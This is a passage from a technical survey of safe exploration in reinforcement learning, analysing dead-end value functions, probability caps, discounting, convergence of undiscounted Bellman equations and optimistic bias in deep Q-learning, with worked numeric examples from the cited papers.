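With γ = 0.99, this is 0.50 for q = 0.01 and 0.09 for q = 0.001, and it approaches 0 as falls get longer. No single divisor or threshold works for every q. A designer who knew q could choose an H that covers 99% of falls, but for q = 0.01, H would be 459 steps and the divisor about 0.01, which would make a 1% chance of immediate failure look like certain failure.

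The calculation is easier for success than for danger. *What are my options?* (Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) looks for different routes that an agent could take across a grid, each within its own "corridor", and derives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the corridor's end. It subtracts the most the agent could earn on the way from the discounted value, then divides the result by the largest value at the end times γ^τ. Here τ is any lower bound on the number of steps needed, such as the straight distance on the grid, and even τ = 0 gives a valid result. A bound on danger instead needs the longest possible delay, which the designer may not know and which may not exist.

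The same asymmetry offers a way to discount without losing security. A discounted rescue value Q_R,γ understates the chance of success, so it errs towards caution. Since Q_R* is never above 1 + Q_D*,

Q_R,γ(s,a) ≤ Q_R*(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q_D*(s,a)

A designer could therefore use the discounted rescue value as the cap, with any γ, but the agent would then be too cautious far from the goal. With γ = 0.99, a perfectly safe action 100 steps from success would have a cap of 0.37, and the caps in a state could easily add up to less than 1.

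### Discounts and thresholds in published methods

The published methods differ both in their discounts and in how they use the resulting values:

| Method | Discount on later failures | Rule or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri | 1 | Cap of 1 + Q_D, or an optional threshold |
| Fatemi and colleagues (2021) | 1 | Q_D thresholds of −0.7 and −0.2 on LifeGate, −0.25 and −0.15 in intensive care |
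| Srinivasan and colleagues | γ_safe | Risk threshold ε, set to 0.05 and 0.2 in the lava-pit comparison |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | γ_risk, from 0 to 1 inclusive | Risk threshold ε_risk, from 0 to 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | γ_safe, from 0 up to but not including 1 | Risk threshold γ_safeᴴ in the theorem, 0.7 in one set of tests |

The meaning of a risk threshold depends on the discount. If γ were 0.99, for example, a threshold of 0.05 would permit an action that leads to certain failure 300 or more steps later. A threshold of 0.2 would permit certain failure from step 162 onwards, and a threshold of 0.7 from step 37.

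Some authors distinguish a discounted value from a probability more carefully than others. Srinivasan and colleagues write that their critic estimates the true probability of failure, but that holds only if γ_safe is 1, and they also use γ_safe to limit how far back the failure signal travels. Thananjeyan and colleagues call their value a "discounted probability of constraint violation" and note that it becomes the ordinary probability when γ_risk is 1. Zhang and colleagues note the same, although their formal definition excludes a discount of 1.

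A discount does help in practice when the critic evaluates the current policy. If an untrained robot has a 1% chance of falling at every step of a very long task, its probability of eventually falling is close to 1 whatever it does now, so an undiscounted critic would reject almost every action. A discounted critic can still assign a higher risk to a step towards the stairwell than to a step away from it. A discount matters less for Q_D*, which is defined by the safest possible behaviour after the current action.

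Q_D* becomes useless if a task never ends and carries some unavoidable risk. A machine with a one-in-a-million chance of failure at every step will eventually fail with probability 1, so by definition all its states are dead ends and all its caps are 0. The construction therefore suits tasks that finish. For open-ended tasks such as exploring Martian terrain, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) instead bases safety on ergodicity, roughly the agent's ability to get back from wherever it goes. Restricting an agent to policies that are guaranteed safe in this sense is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The paper therefore gives an efficient method that keeps the guarantee but may miss the best policy.

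### False solutions without a discount

Removing the discount also makes the Bellman equation harder to solve. With γ below 1, the Bellman update is a contraction, which means that applying it to two tables of values shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to the equation's only solution from any starting table. With γ = 1, the update guarantees only that the largest difference does not grow.

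Take the ledge halfway down the ravine, and suppose the agent can either wait there or jump to its death. Waiting earns 0 and returns the agent to the same choice, so

Q_D(wait) = 0 + max[ Q_D(wait), Q_D(jump) ], with Q_D(jump) = −1

The true value of waiting is 0, but every number from −1 to 0 satisfies the equation. If the table starts at −1, each update copies −1 back into the entry, so waiting always looks fatal. With γ = 0.99, each full update would multiply the value of waiting by 0.99, and it would gradually approach 0.

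Positive numbers also satisfy the equation, and they are more dangerous. If a neural network gives waiting a value of +0.3, the update preserves it. An action that kills the agent with probability 0.3 and otherwise lands it on the ledge then appears to have a value of −0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or −0.09, so its cap is 0.91 instead of the correct 0.7. Clipping the network's values to the range from −1 to 0, as Fatemi and colleagues recommended in 2021, removes the positive solutions but not the negative ones.

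### Starting at zero or at minus one

The starting values matter because of the false solutions. Suppose a program knows the transition probabilities and updates every entry of the table in repeated sweeps. If the table starts at 0, after k sweeps −Q_D is the lowest achievable probability of failing within k steps. The table converges to Q_D*, but it understates the danger along the way. A dead end that leads to failure in exactly 100 steps keeps a value of 0 for 99 sweeps and becomes −1 on the hundredth.

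If the table starts at −1, the program in effect counts an unfinished episode as a failure. After k sweeps, −Q_D is the lowest achievable probability of not succeeding within k steps. This can only overstate the danger, so the caps satisfy the security condition at every stage. However, the table converges to Q_R* − 1, which equals Q_D* only if the agent cannot reduce its risk of failure by continuing forever. If the agent on the ledge can also attempt a climb that succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise kills it, the value of waiting converges to −0.4 instead of 0.

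| | Table starts at 0 | Table starts at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error during exact iteration | Understates danger | Overstates danger |
| Final value | Q_D* | Q_R* − 1 |
| Outcomes that change the table | Failures | Successes |
| Action that nobody has tried | Looks perfectly safe | Looks fatal |

Fatemi and colleagues warn that starting the values at −1 may cause more false alarms, since every untried action appears to lead to a dead end. But they also point out that security requires exact values only for actions certain to lead to a dead end or to failure. A table that starts at −1 has these right from the beginning. They therefore describe learning what to avoid as "exponentially smaller" than learning the best policy. This is true of security, but a table with every entry at −1 is secure only because it forbids everything, and the agent still needs experience of success to learn which actions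 are safe enough to permit.

Starting the values at 0 lets an exploring agent learn from its early failures. It also avoids the false solutions if the values are stored in a table. If the agent can stay safe forever from some state, at least one action there leads only to other such states or to success. The entry for that action starts at 0, and every later target for it is also 0, so the entry never changes. Loops without risk therefore keep their correct value even when the agent learns from random samples.

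A neural network doesn't have this protection. Training on a fall may lower its output for a similar-looking ledge to −0.1. The undiscounted target for waiting there is then also −0.1, so training on waiting doesn't bring the value back up.

### When the undiscounted equation has one solution

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri make the same assumption as the 2021 paper, that every state has a path to a terminal state. This assumption rules out regions the agent can't escape, but not loops like the ledge, which the agent can leave but chooses not to.

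Research on "stochastic shortest path" problems, where an agent pays costs until it reaches a terminal state, shows what is missing. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, proved that the undiscounted equation has a single solution, which exact iteration reaches from any start, under two conditions:

- At least one policy, called a "proper" policy, is certain to end the episode from every state.
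- Every policy that is not proper has an infinite expected cost from at least one state.

*On Boundedness of Q-Learning Iterates for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Yu and Bertsekas, 2013) completed the corresponding proof for Q-learning by showing that the algorithm's estimates can't grow without limit.

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the published assumption about dead ends guarantees a proper policy, since an agent that acts at random will eventually reach a terminal state. But the assumption does not ensure that endless behaviour is penalised. Waiting on the ledge carries no penalty, so the theorem does not apply.

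Two of the 2021 proofs don't account for this. The proof of the three-part split assumes that every episode under the safest policy ends in death or recovery, but the safest policy on the ledge is to wait forever. The split still holds, because an endless episode has a return of 0 and adds nothing to the failure probability. Another proof uses only the Bellman equation to conclude that a state is a dead end if all its actions have a value of −1. The false solution on the ledge also satisfies that equation. The conclusion is correct for the true Q_D*, but a designer can't infer a dead end from a table of −1s just because further updates leave it unchanged.

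The better-known difficulty in this field is the opposite one, that values can be infinite. In Kolobov and colleagues' setting, an episode ends only at the goal, so an agent in a dead end accumulates cost forever, and no proper policy exists if dead ends are unavoidable. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that its own iteration would then not converge, because dead ends have infinite values. It therefore caps the cost of every state at J and modifies the Bellman update so that the optimal capped values are a solution. Capping every state's cost also prevents a distortion that Kolobov and colleagues describe, in which a fixed penalty for dead ends makes some states leading to a dead end appear to have a higher cost than the dead end itself. The dead-end value function needs no cap, since the total cost of an episode is at most 1.

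A designer could force a single solution by adding a tiny penalty for every step or by using a discount just below 1, but the two methods give different answers. On the ledge with the climb, any penalty per step makes the total penalty for waiting forever infinite, so the agent climbs, and the value of waiting approaches −0.4 as the penalty shrinks. A discount adds no penalty for waiting, so the value of waiting is 0 for every γ below 1. The discount is the right choice if staying on the ledge counts as safe, and the penalty is the right choice if the agent must eventually finish.

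A limit on the number of steps also removes endless loops, if the state includes the time remaining. The designer then has to decide whether running out of time counts as failure.

### Bounds from both sides

Even when the equation has one solution, a program needs a rule for when to stop iterating. A common one is to stop when a sweep changes no entry by more than, say, 0.001. With γ = 0.99, the remaining error is at most 99 times the last change, but with γ = 1 there is no such limit. Suppose each step of a fall has a one-in-10,000 chance of reaching the ground. The first sweep changes the dead end's value from 0 to only −0.0001, so the program stops even though the true value is −1.

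Haddad and Monmege (2018), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, solve this problem by iterating from both sides. One estimate starts at the lowest possible probability and rises, while the other starts at the highest and falls. For example, a climber on loose rock might reach safety with probability 0.3 at each attempt, fall to their death with probability 0.1, and otherwise slide back to the same spot. The true risk is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and the two estimates close in on it:

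| Sweeps | Lower estimate of risk | Upper estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| 10 | 0.248 | 0.255 |

The program stops when the gap is small enough, and the true value is certain to lie inside the gap. On the slow fall, the gap would still be 0.9999 after one sweep, so the program would continue.

Riskless loops would make the upper estimate stop at a false solution, so it would never meet the lower one. The algorithm therefore begins by finding every group of states in which the agent can remain for ever, which requires knowing only which transitions are possible. When the aim is to minimise failure, such a group has a risk of 0, and fixing that value in both tables lets the estimates meet.

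The 2021 method comes close to this, though it wasn't designed to. If both of its tables start at 0 and a program updates them exactly, −Q_D rises from 0 and 1 − Q_R falls from 1, so the lowest achievable risk always lies between them. During training, the distance between them shows how much remains uncertain. Learning from samples removes the guarantee, since a few lucky or unlucky episodes can push either estimate past the true value. For an action that nobody has tried, the two estimates stay at 0 and 1, however long the program trains on the same data.

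## What must the learner have experienced before its values can be trusted?

A program given the transition probabilities can compute Q_D* without ever failing, but a learning agent must estimate it from experience. If the agent's value table starts at 0, its only information about danger is the −1 it receives at each failure, and it must fail often enough for that −1 to propagate back to the action that caused the failure.

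### How a failure reaches its cause

Suppose a fall always passes through the same 50 states, and the agent updates one entry per step as it falls. The first fall changes only the last entry, because every earlier update uses a next-state value that is still 0. The second fall also changes the entry before that, and each later fall reaches one entry further back. Even with a step size of 1, the fatal step keeps a value of 0 for the first 50 falls. With a step size of 0.1, its value takes about 500 falls to reach −0.5.

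This count assumes that each state of the fall offers only one action. If there are three, the update copies the highest of their values, and an untried action still has a value of 0, so a state's value drops only after the agent has tried all three. With a step size of 1, the secure random walk needs three falls per state, or 150 in all, because it avoids actions that it has already found fatal. An agent that chooses uniformly needs 275 on average.

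Replay removes most of this delay. If the agent stores a fall and updates its entries from the last step backwards, one sweep carries the −1 through every action the agent took. But replay adds no information about actions the agent did not take, so with three actions per state, the agent must still fall at least three times.

An agent needs far more experience to learn about rare failures. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the agent needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Estimating the risk to within a tenth of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 failures, or about 384,000 trials.

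A fixed step size adds another error. With a step size of 0.1, a failure moves the value of this action from near 0 to about −0.1, which is 100 times the true risk. After 44 safe trials, the estimate falls below the true risk again and stays there until the next failure, so the estimate is too low about 96% of the time.

### What the convergence theorem leaves out

Q-learning usually requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri give a theorem from the 2019 work that removes this requirement for dead ends. Under the theorem, the task values still converge to the optimal ones if there are finitely many states and actions, the task table starts at 0, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the agent follows a secure policy that visits every state outside the dead ends infinitely often.

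A secure policy never takes an action that is certain to lead to a dead end, so that action keeps its initial task value of 0. On the bridge this value is correct because a fall earns nothing, so the agent can stop falling without harming what it learns about the task.

The theorem's wording has two gaps. First, it requires infinitely many visits to each state, but an agent could keep visiting a state without ever trying one of its safe actions. Second, the 2019 definition of a dead end excludes positive rewards but allows negative ones. If a fall gave a reward of −10, an agent that never fell would keep a value of 0 for the fatal step and might rank that step above a safe one with a value of −1.

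A larger problem is that the theorem concerns the task values, whereas a secure policy depends on the dead-end values. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri also cite the theorem as a guarantee that the dead-end values converge. But an unvisited dead end keeps a value of 0 in that table too, where the correct value is −1, so the agent has to enter dead ends to learn about them.

The secure random walk keeps entering dead ends, but at a falling rate. Suppose a plank has one safe action and one that kills the agent at once, and the step size is 0.5. Each death halves the cap on the fatal action's probability. The agent dies about 10 times in its first 1,000 visits to the plank, and about 10 more times in the next million. The fatal action's value converges to −1, but the deaths never stop entirely.

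The theorem doesn't limit the number of deaths or how long convergence takes. This may not matter in a game, where a death wastes a fraction of a second, but a robot's owner needs both limits.

### False alarms that last

The cap makes underestimates of danger easier to correct than overestimates. If the agent underestimates an action's danger, the cap lets it try the action often, and the failures soon correct the value. If it overestimates the danger, it tries the action less often and so collects less of the evidence that would correct the mistake.

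For example, an action might have a true risk of 1% but fail on its first three trials. With a step size of 0.5, its value is then −0.875 and its cap is 0.125. If the only other action has a cap of 1, the agent tries this action on one visit in nine. If a neural network instead gave this action a value of −0.99 because the action resembled a fatal one, the agent would try it on one visit in 101.

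A value of exactly −1 makes a mistaken estimate permanent. Many learners set the step size to 1/n on the nth trial, which makes the value a plain average and satisfies the usual conditions for convergence. But if the first trial fails, the average is −1 and the cap on the action's probability is 0, so the agent never tries that action again as long as another is available. An action with a 10% risk therefore has a 10% chance of being permanently excluded after its first trial. A designer can prevent this by keeping every cap slightly above 0, but this causes a few more deaths from actions that really are fatal.

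### Is learning what to avoid an exponentially smaller problem?

Fatemi and colleagues argue in their 2021 appendix that the agent doesn't need accurate values everywhere. They prove that a cap of 1 + Q_D satisfies the security condition even if Q_D is only an estimate, under three assumptions:

- Every action in a dead end has an estimated value of exactly −1.
- Every other estimate is no higher than the value that one exact Bellman update would give it.
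- No estimate is positive.

They conclude that, in each state, only the values of actions that are certain to lead to a dead end need to converge fully, including those taken from states that are not dead ends themselves. Since a dead end leads only to other dead ends or to failure, the agent can learn these values without knowing anything about the rest of the problem. It can ignore the sequences of events that might follow its other actions, and the number of such sequences grows exponentially with their length. This is the basis of their claim that learning what to avoid is "exponentially smaller" than learning the best policy.

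However, the second assumption already contains most of what the agent has to learn. The agent steps off the bridge from a plank, which is not a dead end, so the first assumption does not cover that step. But a Bellman update would give the step a value of −1, so the second assumption requires its estimate to be −1 already. Likewise, an action that leads to a dead end half the time must have an estimate of −0.5 or lower. Under this assumption, the estimates cannot understate the risk of entering a dead end, and the security condition follows almost immediately.

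A table that starts at 0 violates the assumption at every fatal step the learner has not tried. Starting the table at −1 satisfies the assumption at first, but a lucky success can raise the value of a risky action too far.

The comparison with sequences is also misleading, because Q-learning stores one value for each pair of state and action and uses the Bellman equation to avoid following every sequence separately. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) mentions several algorithms, including a slightly modified Q-learning, with proven limits on how many steps the agent spends behaving clearly worse than the best policy. These limits are polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. The secure random walk's exponential advantage on the bridge was over random exploration, and these algorithms explore more efficiently.

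The set of dead ends may also be large. If each plank has its own 50-step fall on either side, there are 100 dead-end states for every plank. Fatemi and colleagues do show that the values inside dead ends depend on nothing outside them, so an agent can learn these values from failures alone.

### Actions missing from the records

An agent that explores can correct an overly optimistic value by trying the action, but a program that learns from fixed records can't. Suppose 1,000 patients reached the same stage of an illness, doctors tried 24 of the 25 available treatments on them, and all the patients died at the next step. If the values in the table start at 0, those 24 treatments end up with values near −1, but the untried one stays at 0. The state's value is the maximum over all 25 treatments, so it is also 0, and the state looks perfectly safe. So does any earlier treatment that led patients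 there. Recording another 1,000 deaths after the same 24 treatments wouldn't change the untried treatment's value.

A neural network would give the missing treatment a value extrapolated from similar patients and treatments. This guess might be good, but the maximum uses it only when it is the highest of the 25 values, which favours guesses that are too high. Missing data therefore tend to make danger look smaller than it is. Fatemi and colleagues reduced the effect by judging each state by the median of its treatment values instead of the maximum. But training still used the maximum, and they acknowledge that it probably still extrapolated.

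The program could instead take the maximum only over treatments that appear in the records, as Batch-Constrained Q-learning approximately does. The state in the example would then have a value near −1. If the untried treatment would cure the patient, the state is not a dead end and that value is a false alarm. The records include only courses of treatment that somebody tried, so we can't tell from them which of the two values is right.

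### Hidden causes

More records don't help if something missing from them affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose doctors can tell which patients are severely ill, but the records don't include this. A drug lowers the death rate from 60% to 50% among severe cases and from 10% to 5% among mild ones. Doctors give the drug to 90 of 100 severe cases and 10 of 100 mild ones.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Expected deaths | Apparent risk |
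|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 90 patients, 50% die | 10 patients, 5% die | 45.5 of 100 | 45.5% |
| No drug | 10 patients, 60% die | 90 patients, 10% die | 15 of 100 | 15% |

The drug helps both groups, but the learned dead-end values would be about −0.455 with it and −0.15 without it. The cap would therefore allow the program to choose the drug at most 54.5% of the time and to withhold it up to 85% of the time. Data from a million patients would only make the estimates of these wrong values more precise. Conversely, a harmful drug would look safe if doctors gave it only to their strongest patients.

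The recorded state isn't Markov, because the outcome depends on something the state leaves out. An agent that explores for itself avoids this bias when its choices depend only on the recorded state, since the hidden severity then can't influence which action it takes. Fatemi and colleagues list the "causal entanglement" of treatments and outcomes among the questions they left for further work.

### How much can an agent learn without failing?

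Even an agent that could fail any number of times without penalty would be limited in what it could learn. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, consider an agent with two actions. With probability p, one leads to a permanent refuge and the other to a permanent trap. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. Until it has left its starting state at least once, it cannot tell which action is which.

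To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent needs at least this many trials:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 trials for p = 0.001 and 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. A designer who doesn't know p can't know when the agent has had enough trials. Yang and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every goal without a known deadline in their formal language, including "never reach the trap". The dead-end value measures this goal, since it counts a failure however late it comes.

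The example also shows why tiny errors in Q_D can matter. Q_D* is −p for the bad action and 0 for the good one. If p is one in a million, these values are almost equal. But the risk accumulates, as with the delivery robot's shortcut, and an agent that always takes the bad action is certain to end in the trap.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the task lasts 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the worst policy has about a one in 10,000 chance of entering the trap. Knowing a lower limit on p also works. If p is at least 0.01, then 299 trials give a 95% chance of seeing where an action leads.

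The problem is worse when a failure is permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that have a single life, with no new episode after a mistake. It asks what happens to an agent that is guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment that a computer could simulate. This standard is lenient because the agent only has to do as well as is still possible from its present situation, so even an agent at the bottom of a ravine can meet it.

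Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call an agent in the second state "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world can nearly always find a way to harm itself. They first show that the agent must keep trying everything. However often jumping off a bridge has gone badly, there is a possible world in which the next jump brings the greatest reward for ever, and an agent that stopped jumping would miss it. They then show that if each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows.

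The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't already offer nearly maximal reward for ever. More importantly, it applies only to agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every computable world. AIXI, an idealised agent, also considers every computable world, but it weights them by probability and has no such guarantee. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI may decide, depending on its initial beliefs and experience, that exploring is no longer worth the risk, a decision they consider reasonable.

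An agent could also explore only where it can probably get back. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* calls a policy δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time can return home with probability at least δ. The paper shows that the agent can't check this by averaging the possible models of its environment into one. For example, a door might be equally likely to open always or never. In the average model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying seems certain to get out, but it actually has a 50% chance of being stuck for ever.

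The same mistake could affect a dead-end value computed from an average model. The average model treats a fixed but unknown fact as if it were redrawn at random at every step, so many states look escapable when they may not be.

### Prior knowledge instead of failures

An agent with no information about its environment can't guarantee that its first move is safe. If it faces two identical buttons and one is fatal, it has a 50% chance of dying whichever it presses. Any method that guarantees safety from the start therefore relies on something the designer already knows.

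Cohen and colleagues rely on a mentor for that knowledge. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. When it expects to learn enough from exploring, it lets the mentor choose the actions. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help falls to 0. The mentor must be someone who won't cause a disaster, but need not be an expert at the task.

Roderick and colleagues give the agent a starting region known to be safe, together with "analogies" between situations. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. The agent receives a function that matches positions on one rope to positions on the other, and a limit on how much the transition probabilities can differ between them. It can then use practice on the low rope to learn how a step on the high rope will turn out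 before taking that step.

Roderick and colleagues' algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration, first plans an optimistic route to the goal. It follows the route only if it can establish that the agent will take only actions from which it can return safely. Otherwise it explores safe actions that are analogous to the uncertain ones. They prove that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action during training and behaves nearly optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. They measure optimality against the best policy that stays within the safe region, since the best policy overall might cross a dangerous one.

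The proof requires a good deal of information. The agent must know the rewards, and therefore which actions are immediately dangerous, but it still has to work out which ones lead to "delayed danger", as when a walker has lost balance but not yet hit the ground. The method also assumes a minimum size for every non-zero transition probability, which is one way to get around Yang and colleagues' result. If the analogies are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent can't safely test them on the high rope.

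Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, start from a complete policy that is already safe. They point out that safety critics need unsafe transitions to estimate risk, and they want to train without any. Their agent collects its experience with this "behaviour policy", which stays within safe states. The policy needs to be varied enough to explore, but it doesn't have to be good at the task. It can come from an existing controller or from records of safe behaviour.

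Without failures, ordinary Q-learning could still overvalue an action that the behaviour policy never takes. Lim and colleagues therefore replace the maximum in the update with an average that favours familiar actions:

target = r + γw ln Σ_a′ b(s′,a′) exp[ Q(s′,a′)/w ]

Here b is the probability that the behaviour policy chooses the action, with a small amount added so that it is never 0, and w controls how far the agent may depart from that policy. Suppose a familiar action has a probability of 0.99 and a value of 0.5, and an almost untried one has a probability of 0.01 and a mistaken value of 1. The ordinary maximum is 1, but the new average is about 0.51 with w = 1 and 0.59 with w = 0.1, so the mistaken value has much less influence. As w approaches 0, the average approaches the ordinary maximum.

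Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in the ice, and on Cart-Pole. On FrozenLake, it learned to outperform the behaviour policy faster and more consistently than standard Q-learning trained with the same behaviour policy. On Cart-Pole, it reached the best possible score in the settings with discrete actions, where most rival methods failed or were unstable. But with continuous actions and a behaviour policy imitated from records, it was too cautious and scored poorly, which Lim and colleagues attribute to imperfect imitation.

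The method assumes that the behaviour policy is safe, so it doesn't prove that its training is safe. Lim and colleagues call this assumption mainly conceptual and allow a small probability of unsafe states in practice. The final policy also gives every action some probability, including those the behaviour policy always avoided.

Only failures change a dead-end value function, so one that starts at 0 would stay there when trained on data without failures, and even fatal actions would keep a probability cap of 1. If it started at −1 instead, the agent could take only actions the behaviour policy had already tried, and it would never discover whether an untried action was actually fatal.

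## How much error in the learned values can the guarantee absorb?

The security guarantee holds however far the learned Q_D falls below the true Q_D*, but it tolerates very little error in the other direction. If Q_D is at or below Q_D*, the cap 1 + Q_D is no higher than 1 + Q_D*, so a policy that stays within it is still secure. An overestimate raises the cap and can let the agent take a dangerous action too often.

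There is some room for optimism, because the exact cap is lower than the condition's own limit by M_D, the risk of failing later despite acting as safely as possible. The policy therefore remains secure as long as

Q_D(s,a) ≤ Q_D*(s,a) + M_D(s,a)

For the agent that could run, walk or wait, the learned values can be too high by 0.1, 0.225 and 0.25 respectively. But a step off the bridge has an M_D of 0, so any overestimate of its value breaks the condition. The same is true of every action certain to lead to a dead end or failure.

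### A margin for error

Suppose the designer knows that no learned value is too high by more than ε. For an action whose immediate danger P_D + F_D is at least λ, the cap then guarantees only

π(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q_D*(s,a) + ε ≤ 1 − λ + ε

Even a small ε can matter when the agent faces the same danger repeatedly. On the calm ten-step bridge, suppose both sideways steps have a learned value of −0.95 instead of −1. Their caps are then 0.05 each, and the cap on going forward is 1. An agent that sets its probabilities by dividing each cap by the sum of the caps goes forward with probability 1/1.1, or 0.91, at each step. It crosses in only 39% of attempts, whereas with exact values it would always cross.

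Subtracting ε from the cap restores the original limit:

π(s,a) ≤ max[ 0, 1 + Q_D(s,a) − ε ]

If the errors can be up to ε in either direction, this corrected cap may be up to 2ε below the exact one. The designer also has to know ε, the largest overestimate for any action in any state, including states the agent has never visited. Measuring ε would require knowing Q_D*.

### Values that agree with their own updates

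Proposition 1 of Fatemi and colleagues, whose assumptions the previous section described, states that the cap 1 + Q_D is secure if (1) every action in a dead end has a value of −1, (2) no other value is higher than its exact Bellman update, and (3) no value is positive. The designer doesn't need to know ε.

The proof splits the update by the type of next state, as for Q_D*. Dead ends again contribute −P_D and failure states −F_D. All remaining states contribute some amount −β, which the third condition prevents from being positive. The second condition then gives

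Q_D(s,a) ≤ −P_D(s,a) − F_D(s,a) − β(s,a) ≤ −P_D(s,a) − F_D(s,a)

Adding 1 to both ends gives the limit that the security condition sets.

In a finite problem, these conditions make Q_D pessimistic everywhere. A Bellman update preserves order, so if one table of values lies at or below another, it still does after both are updated. By the second condition, repeated updates never lower Q_D. By the third, Q_D starts at or below a table of zeros, so it stays at or below that table as both are updated. The table of zeros converges to Q_D*, so the original Q_D must be at or below Q_D*. The proposition therefore doesn't extend the guarantee to any optimistic estimate. Its advantage is that checking it involves comparing the learned values with each other, although an exact comparison still requires the transition probabilities.

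According to Fatemi and colleagues, a table that starts with non-positive values meets the third condition, and so does a neural network if the designer clips its values as described earlier. The clipping must happen during training, because clipping a positive value afterwards doesn't correct the other values the network has already learned from it.

Another remark covers dead ends whose values have fallen only to −(1 − ε). The guarantee then weakens to

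π(s,a) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)λ

With ε = 0.1, the cap on the probability of choosing an action that leads to a dead end 80% of the time is 28% instead of 20%. Fatemi and colleagues suggest making the thresholds more conservative to compensate. If the designer knows ε, dividing Q_D by 1 − ε before calculating the cap also works.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. The exact value of any fixed policy satisfies it, so a safety critic that predicted the current policy's failures perfectly, without a discount, would give a valid cap. A table that starts at −1 also satisfies the condition but produces more false alarms. Fatemi and colleagues expect the condition to hold for many actions once training has converged, but they concede that it may fail with neural networks and that any overestimate violates it. At convergence, each value should equal its update, so if a network's remaining errors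 are as likely to be positive as negative, about half of its values will break the condition.

### Why deep Q-learning errs on the dangerous side

Q-learning turns errors in both directions into an optimistic bias. Suppose a patient's state has 25 possible treatments, all with a true value of −0.5, and the learned values have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The Bellman update uses only the highest of the 25 learned values, which is about −0.30 on average, so the state appears to carry a 30% risk of death instead of 50%. With two treatments, the highest value would average about −0.44.

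Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, show that the highest estimate can be too high even when the errors aren't independent or random. If m actions have the same true value, and their estimates have an average error of zero and a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). The theorem applies directly to dead ends, the states that matter most here, because every action in a dead end has the same true value, −1. Clipping the estimates at −1 makes the bias worse because it removes underestimates, which are the cautious errors.

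The bias then spreads to earlier states. In a fall through five states, each with 25 actions and the same independent errors as above, the state just above the ground appears to have a value of −0.80 instead of −1. The estimate for the state before it builds on that value and adds its own bias, giving −0.61. By the fifth state up, the estimate is about −0.02, so the step that caused the fall looks almost harmless.

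Falls of random length are even more sensitive. If each step ends the fall with probability q, and taking the maximum adds a bias b to each update, the dead end's learned value settles at

V_D = −1 + b/q

When q = 0.01, a bias of 0.005 in the learned value halves the apparent danger, and a bias of 0.01 removes it. The error in a dead end's learned value depends on how many steps pass before the episode ends, even though the exact value does not.

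A discount factor γ below 1 limits how much error accumulates across updates. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a standard bound in which an error of at most δ per update adds up to at most δ/(1 − γ). Without a discount, only the end of the episode or the clipping limits the accumulated error.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of values, Q and Q′. It uses one to choose the best next action and the other to evaluate it:

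target = r + γQ′(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′,a′)

If the two sets have independent errors, an action that Q overestimates by chance is no more likely than any other to be overestimated by Q′. In the example with 25 treatments, the average target is then the correct −0.5. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks as Double DQN, which takes Q′ from an older copy of the same network. In six Atari games, an ordinary DQN consistently overestimated the value of its own policy, sometimes vastly, and in two of them its scores fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the true values, and its training was more stable. The games were deterministic, so the errors did not come from chance in the environment.

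However, the older copy shares many of the newer network's errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only partly reducing the bias. Even removing the bias completely would not guarantee the cap, because estimates that are correct on average are still too high for some actions. Neither network can correct the value of a treatment that is missing from the records.

### Training the values to be pessimistic

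A designer can instead push the learned values down on purpose. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the training objective:

minimise α × (average Q over actions drawn from μ) + ½ × (average squared difference between Q and its target in the data)

Here μ is a distribution over actions that the designer chooses, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In a table, if an action makes up a fraction b of the data in some state, one round of training gives it the value

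Q(s,a) = target − α μ(a)/b(a)

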